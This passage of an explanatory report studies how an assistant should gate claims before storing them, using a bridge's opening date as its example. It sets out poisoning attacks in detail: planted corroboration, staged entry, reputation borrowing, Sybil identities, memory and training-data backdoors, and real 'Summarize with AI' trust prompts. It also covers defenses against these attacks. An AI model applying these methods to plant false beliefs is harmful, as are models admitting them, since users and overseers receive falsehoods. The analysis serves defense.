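Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for. They conclude that it produced general skepticism instead of better discrimination, since models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. The stronger models did somewhat better. On a scale where 1 means full reliance on the source, the checklist lowered Opus 4.5's reliance by 0.39 for impossible statistics and 0.18 for valid ones, and GPT-5.4's by 0.22 and 0.04. Newer models may do better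 still, but these results are a reason to check each claim separately before combining it with others.

But a separate rating step doesn't always help much. *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model rate the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before it rewrote its answers to questions about common misconceptions. The score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested conflicts between text passages and knowledge graph triples, and concluded that current models have no robust way to judge which is more reliable.

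### What the tests count as correct

These results are hard to compare because "correct" has a different meaning in nearly every test.

| Test | What counted as correct | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Vault | Agreement with Freebase or with people's research | How accurate each website was |
| A-MAC | A memory worth keeping | Whether the memory was true |
| ConsistencyGate | Agreement with the source text | A store that already held errors |
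| Liu and Zhao | Support in the earlier conversation | Whether the speakers were right |
| Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon | A document on the right topic | Whether the document was accurate |
| Schuster and colleagues | Neither value, since both were fictional | Whether the favored sources deserved it |

*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, illustrates the same difficulty. One task gives a model a question and a single document that contains an answer but is fictional or has no named author, and scores the model on whether it ignores the document. Ignoring such documents is sensible, but the score doesn't show how often the resulting answers are true.

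Only Knowledge Vault's second set of labels came from people who researched the facts, and that test had no track records for individual sources. None of the gate tests varied the accuracy of both the store and the source, so they can't show when one criterion should outweigh the other.

The roads department could run such a test on 200 bridges whose opening dates an archivist had verified. It would put a wrong date or a related false claim in the store for half the bridges, then offer the gate true and false dates from sources with known good or poor records. Comparing the admission rates would show how much a good source helps when the store is wrong, and how much the store helps when the source is poor. The archivist's dates would have to stay out of the store until the test was over.

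## How attackers exploit each criterion

A test on 200 bridges would show how a gate handles random mistakes, but an attacker chooses false claims to get past the gate. A gate could therefore do well on the test and still admit those claims. Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for planting false content where an AI system will learn, retrieve or remember it.

Suppose the bridge opened in 1936, but a firm that sells inspections wants the assistant to believe it opened in 1931. Under the ninety-year rule, the false date would make an inspection five years overdue. The firm can't edit the store, but it can publish web pages that the assistant reads.

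### What it costs to plant a date

The false date has a prior of 5%, the gate has a threshold of 60%, and the assistant gives each unknown page a likelihood ratio of 2.

| What the firm publishes | Probability of 1931 | Gate at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One page | 10% | Reject |
| Four pages that the gate counts as independent | 46% | Reject |
| Five pages that the gate counts as independent | 63% | Admit |
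| Five pages that the gate counts as copies of one | 10% | Reject |
| One page, after an earlier planted claim has raised the prior to 50% | 67% | Admit |

If copies count once, the firm has to disguise the pages' common origin, raise the prior, or make its pages look more reliable.

It could first make itself look reliable by publishing correct dates for other bridges, copied from the register. The next table assumes that the assistant checks all of these dates, starts from the uniform prior, and expects errors to be split evenly between two wrong years.

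| Correct dates on each site before the false one | Likelihood ratio of each site | Sites needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 14 | 30 | 1 |

The gate multiplies the ratios of sources it treats as independent, so two sites with two correct dates each carry as much weight as one site with fourteen. Requiring a long record from a single source therefore gives little protection if the gate also accepts several sources with short records.

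### Planted corroboration and independence checks

In planted corroboration, an attacker publishes several sources that support the same false claim. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tested this on a system that answers questions from the five passages its search ranks highest. For each question, they added three passages that supported one false answer in different words. At least one reached the top five in 94.1% of cases. All three did in 52.9%, giving the false answer a majority. An attacker therefore only needs to outnumber the honest pages that the search returns, not all the honest pages on the web.

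The table compares several defenses. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG rely on agreement among the passages, while CoordGuard, the researchers' own method, treats close agreement as suspicious.

| Defense | Attacker's answer given, if the search returned a planted passage | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG | 51.2% | 21.6% |
| CoordGuard, removing every suspicious group | 16.7% | 19.2% |
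| CoordGuard, removing only the most suspicious groups | 33.1% | 31.5% |

The defenses based on agreement gave the attacker's answer 23% of the time when the search returned one planted passage, but 59% when it returned three. ConsistencyGate would have a similar weakness if the planted text were already in its store.

CoordGuard looks for passages that are unusually similar in meaning both to one another and to the question. Removing these groups worked much better than removing the same number of passages at random, which left the attack succeeding 48% of the time. But honest pages about the same fact are also similar. The stricter version of CoordGuard removed passages for about 90% of unattacked questions, and so lost many correct answers. A small model with seven billion parameters wrote the answers, and a stronger one might resist more of the false answers.

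Simpler checks look for repeated wording. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one earlier attack on agent memory needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, so basic deduplication would stop it. Attackers can get past that check by rewording the text. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) contains groups of six passages that support the same false answer. On average, two passages in a group share 32% of the distinct words they use between them, and no pair shares more than 60%.

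Copy detection based on shared mistakes can also miss a group of sites that give the same false date for a bridge, if the sites are accurate about every other bridge and the program has already accepted the false date as true. A designer could instead group pages by owner, author or original document. The program would then count five pages owned by one firm as a single source, unless the firm had registered them under different names.

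A single planted document can also work when little else covers the subject. *MIRAGE* (2025) describes an attack that adds one document to a collection containing one correct document. The attack became steadily less successful as the number of correct documents rose from one to five, but it still worked. In one example, GPT-5-thinking dismissed a genuine Reuters report as an early, conflicting account.

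### Staged entry and quarantine

In staged entry, an attacker plants harmless-looking claims that make a later false one easier to admit. The firm might first publish that the bridge had no footway until 1936. Nothing in the store contradicts this, and it would explain why people still paid for the ferry after 1931. If this claim raises the prior for the 1931 date to 50%, one more page supporting that date is enough to get it admitted.

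The footway claim also has to pass the gate. If the assistant knows nothing about footways and gives the claim a prior of 50%, one page is enough, so the attack takes two pages instead of five. But these priors are inconsistent. If the footway claim would make the 1931 claim 50% probable, and the 1931 claim is only 5% probable now, the footway claim can be at most 10% probable. It would then need four pages, and the attack would again take five.

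The attack also depends on the assistant treating an admitted claim as certain. If the footway claim starts at its maximum prior of 10%, the bridge can have opened in 1931 only if that claim is true. After those four pages, the footway claim is 64% probable and the 1931 date is half as probable, at 32%. The page giving the 1931 date then raises that date's probability only to 48%. Storing each claim's probability would therefore help if the assistant used it in later calculations.

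*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested direct and staged attacks on ten language models, using 1,227 cases. In one staged case, an attacker tells an agent on separate occasions that a company has two environments for deploying software, that the new one is faster, and that the new one has a certain address. Only the address is false. With results for all three kinds of attack combined, agents without a defense did what the attacker intended in 55% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

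Checking each record for consistency as the agent stored it substantially reduced attacks that used one openly false record. It did not reliably stop attacks split over several records, or attacks in which a stored instruction does nothing until a particular situation arises, such as the preparation of a monthly report. A check that covers one record at a time can't detect harm that depends on later records or situations.

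Quarantine, or holding a doubtful claim until someone confirms it, works best against a direct attack. The assistant would hold the 1931 date because it conflicts with what the assistant already accepts about the ferry. It would not hold the footway claim, and once it admitted that claim, the date would no longer seem to conflict with the ferry information.

Quarantine can also protect a false claim that arrived first. If the firm supplied the only date for a newly listed bridge, the engineer's correct date would conflict with it, and the assistant would hold the correct date for review. The reviewer should therefore check both claims, starting with how the older one entered the store.

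### Borrowed reputations and limits on influence

An attacker can impersonate a source that has a track record instead of earning one. A page mistaken for the engineer's register gets the register's likelihood ratio of 18, which raises the probability of 1931 from 5% to 49%. One unknown page then raises it to 65%, and the gate admits 1931. Checking the first page's web address or digital signature would expose the impersonation.

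Neither check helps if the attacker alters the real site. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) cites an earlier demonstration that an attacker could poison at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. An altered page still benefits from its record of reliability, and the provenance label naming the site is still correct. Comparing the page with an older copy could reveal the change, but many changes are honest corrections.

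An attacker can also behave honestly until a lie is worth telling. After fourteen correct dates, the firm's site can get the false date 1931 admitted without support from another source. If the archivist later discovers the error, the site still has fourteen correct dates out of fifteen and a likelihood ratio of 15, enough to get any claim with a prior above about 9% admitted. Treating a deliberate lie like an ordinary mistake is too lenient, but the assistant may not be able to tell them apart.

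Limiting each source's influence makes betrayal harder. If no source could have a likelihood ratio above 10, the site with fourteen correct dates would raise the probability of 1931 to only 34%. The firm could still get around the limit by using two sites with shorter records. The limit would also apply to honest sources, so no source alone could establish a true date with a prior of 5%, however good its record.

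A source with a bad record can also start again under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) studied communities where members can change identity very easily. They found that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established members.

A gate could apply this by giving every unchecked source a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 2. Five new pages, or five hundred, would then leave the probability of the 1931 date at 5%. Honest new sources would also have no effect on the assistant's estimates until somebody checked them.

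### False identities and anchors

Sybils are false identities controlled by one person. As Jonathan Traupman explains, Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that every symmetric reputation system is vulnerable to them. A system is symmetric if it calculates reputations only from the pattern of relations among members, so renaming the members would not change the score at any position. The result assumes that attackers can freely create identities and relations among them, and it excludes trivial systems that give everyone the same reputation.

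An attacker can build a fake copy of the entire network, in which every honest member, including the one with the highest reputation, has a counterfeit in the same position. A symmetric reputation system scores members only by their position in the network, so it gives each counterfeit the same score as the original.

The exception is a system that measures reputation from a particular trusted member. If the department starts from its archivist, a copied network gets no reputation unless the archivist, or somebody the archivist trusts directly or through others, vouches for one of its members. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which such a system resists false identities. Roughly, trust must not grow as it passes from one member to the next, and a member must not gain by splitting into several identities. Resistance can mean that no false identity scores higher than its creator did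 alone, or that none overtakes a member who had ranked above its creator.

The theorem concerns networks of relations among members, not claims about bridges, but it helps explain why truth discovery is weak without known facts. Accu starts every source at the same accuracy, so renaming the sources makes no difference. Verified dates break this symmetry, because sources that agree with them start at a higher accuracy than equally coherent sources that don't.

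Even with anchors, false identities can cause problems. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) discusses a method that treats trust like water flowing through pipes from a trusted member. No false identity can score higher than its creator, but each may score nearly as high, so the combined reputation of many can grow without limit. If the assistant counted their reports separately, the firm could still get its five votes. A better rule would limit the combined influence of all sources that depend on the same link to the archivist.

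Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that no reputation system can be general, work without trusted parties and resist false identities all at once. The department can give up the second property because its archivist can serve as a trusted party. It would still be exposed to the archivist's errors and to attackers who copy enough verified dates to earn a good score.

### Poisoned memories and provenance labels

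Agent memories are easier to poison than a public encyclopedia because an agent may store whatever it reads during a task. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) put one malicious instruction into something an agent read in its first session, then had the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session. The last column shows the results when the researchers adapted the instruction to the memory system.

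| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the instruction | Runs affected later | Runs affected after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 46% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 15% | 40% |
| Memora | 98% | 39% | 67% |

The first two columns of figures are for the original instruction. Most of the systems stored it almost every time, but they differed in how often they retrieved it. Graphiti retrieved it for a third of later tasks and A-MEM for 90%, so a second check at retrieval could still be worthwhile after a bad entry has passed the first. In some runs, the agent also wrote new memories containing the instruction, so deleting the original entry would not have removed it completely.

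Existing memories provided some protection. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the instruction affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta. In Memora, 45% of runs still had at least one affected task. These attacks were meant to change the agent's actions rather than its beliefs about the world, so the rates for a false opening date could differ.

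*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of memory poisoning on two agents and reports an average success rate of 50.46%. Existing defenses against malicious instructions gave only partial protection. The paper attributes part of the danger to agents retrieving stored entries without verifying where they came from.

An earlier attack, MINJA, planted records in an agent's memory by asking the agent ordinary questions, without direct access to the memory. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, it planted them more than 95% of the time and achieved its aim more than 70% of the time. TechRadar also cites a 2026 paper's warning that these tests took place under idealized conditions.

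Provenance labels are meant to keep an agent from mistaking text from an unknown page for something it learned from its user. The security company Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, the type of source, whether the user has confirmed it, and a risk score. The score would rise if the memory contained wording meant to control future behavior, or a company or web address the agent had never seen. The agent would also ask the user about any memory that contradicted an existing one. TechRadar notes that these measures make poisoning harder but do not change how the agent treats a false memory that gets through.

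The labels also need protection. In *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the memories unchanged but removed or altered the information about which ones were still valid. Accuracy on one set of questions fell by 40.54 percentage points. The researchers studied faults rather than attacks, but an attacker who could edit the labels could exploit the same weakness. As with the bridge sensor, only the program that fetches a page should be able to write its source label.

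### Poisoned training data

An attacker could also try to influence the language model that judges whether claims fit. Researchers used to assume that this required controlling a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for large models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents trained a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

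About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, but 100 were not. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. More clean data did not dilute the attack as researchers had expected, although further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar attack that made a model switch languages.

This doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a model believe the bridge opened in 1931. The trigger phrase had no competing meaning in the clean data, but a false date would compete with any pages that gave the true one. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each false fact they implanted. Still, a little-known bridge may have few pages that give the true date, and the small models described earlier were no more likely to learn the truth than consistent false rules.

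A designer can reduce the risk by checking claims against verified records as well as the model's general knowledge. Filtering the training data would help against obvious gibberish, but *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* argues that text meant to change a model's beliefs would probably pass most filters.

### Attacks seen in use

Outside the laboratory, some companies have tried to make AI assistants treat them as reliable sources. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to influence an assistant's memory. Many were behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button gave the assistant a prompt to summarize a page and remember the company as a trusted source.

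All of the companies were real businesses, not criminal groups. One prompt promoted a web address easily confused with that of a well-known site. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a site may extend that trust to comments strangers leave there. Microsoft gives no success rate, but says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviors.

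A simple provenance label might not catch these prompts, because they arrive through the user's own session and the assistant could record the user as their source. The department could instead calculate a source's reliability only from checked claims, and forbid anyone from setting it through conversation.

Governments and their contractors have also published material apparently meant for chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a fake think tank's website that published more than half a million words and a hundred reports in nine days. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm created the site and the Israeli government paid the firm through subcontracts. The article reports no measurement of whether the site changed any chatbot's answers.

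NewsGuard, an organization that rates news sites, audited ten AI tools for false stories from Pravda, a Moscow-based propaganda network. The tools repeated the stories in 33% of cases, according to Pepik Hipik's Czech blog post *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence* (2026).

The British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims from a Russian organization under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported or strengthened the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rejected them.

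The largest of these studies, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), found a much smaller effect. It put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 responses. Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the responses that presented the Kremlin's view also challenged it.

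Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier studies exaggerated the problem mainly because they were too small. A small sample makes a result less certain but doesn't by itself bias it upward. The choice of questions could bias it upward, and Greene and Shapiro also criticize earlier studies for not explaining that choice.

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of its 128 answers. In a smaller test, described in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally renowned artists had criticized Armenia's prime minister. Fact-checkers had exposed fake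 videos of two rock stars doing so months before the test, but 11 of the 24 answers were yes.

These findings can all be correct, because a major subject like the war in Ukraine has many reliable reports that compete with planted ones, while an obscure subject may have none. *MIRAGE* found the same pattern under controlled conditions. However, none of these studies compared the models' answers with and without the planted pages, so they can't show how much of the false content came from deliberate poisoning.

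The opening date of a county bridge is closer to an obscure subject than to the war in Ukraine. GDI suggests keeping an up-to-date list of sites that researchers have linked to hostile governments, and excluding those sites. A similar list would help the department against firms it had already caught, but not against a site that one of them had just registered.
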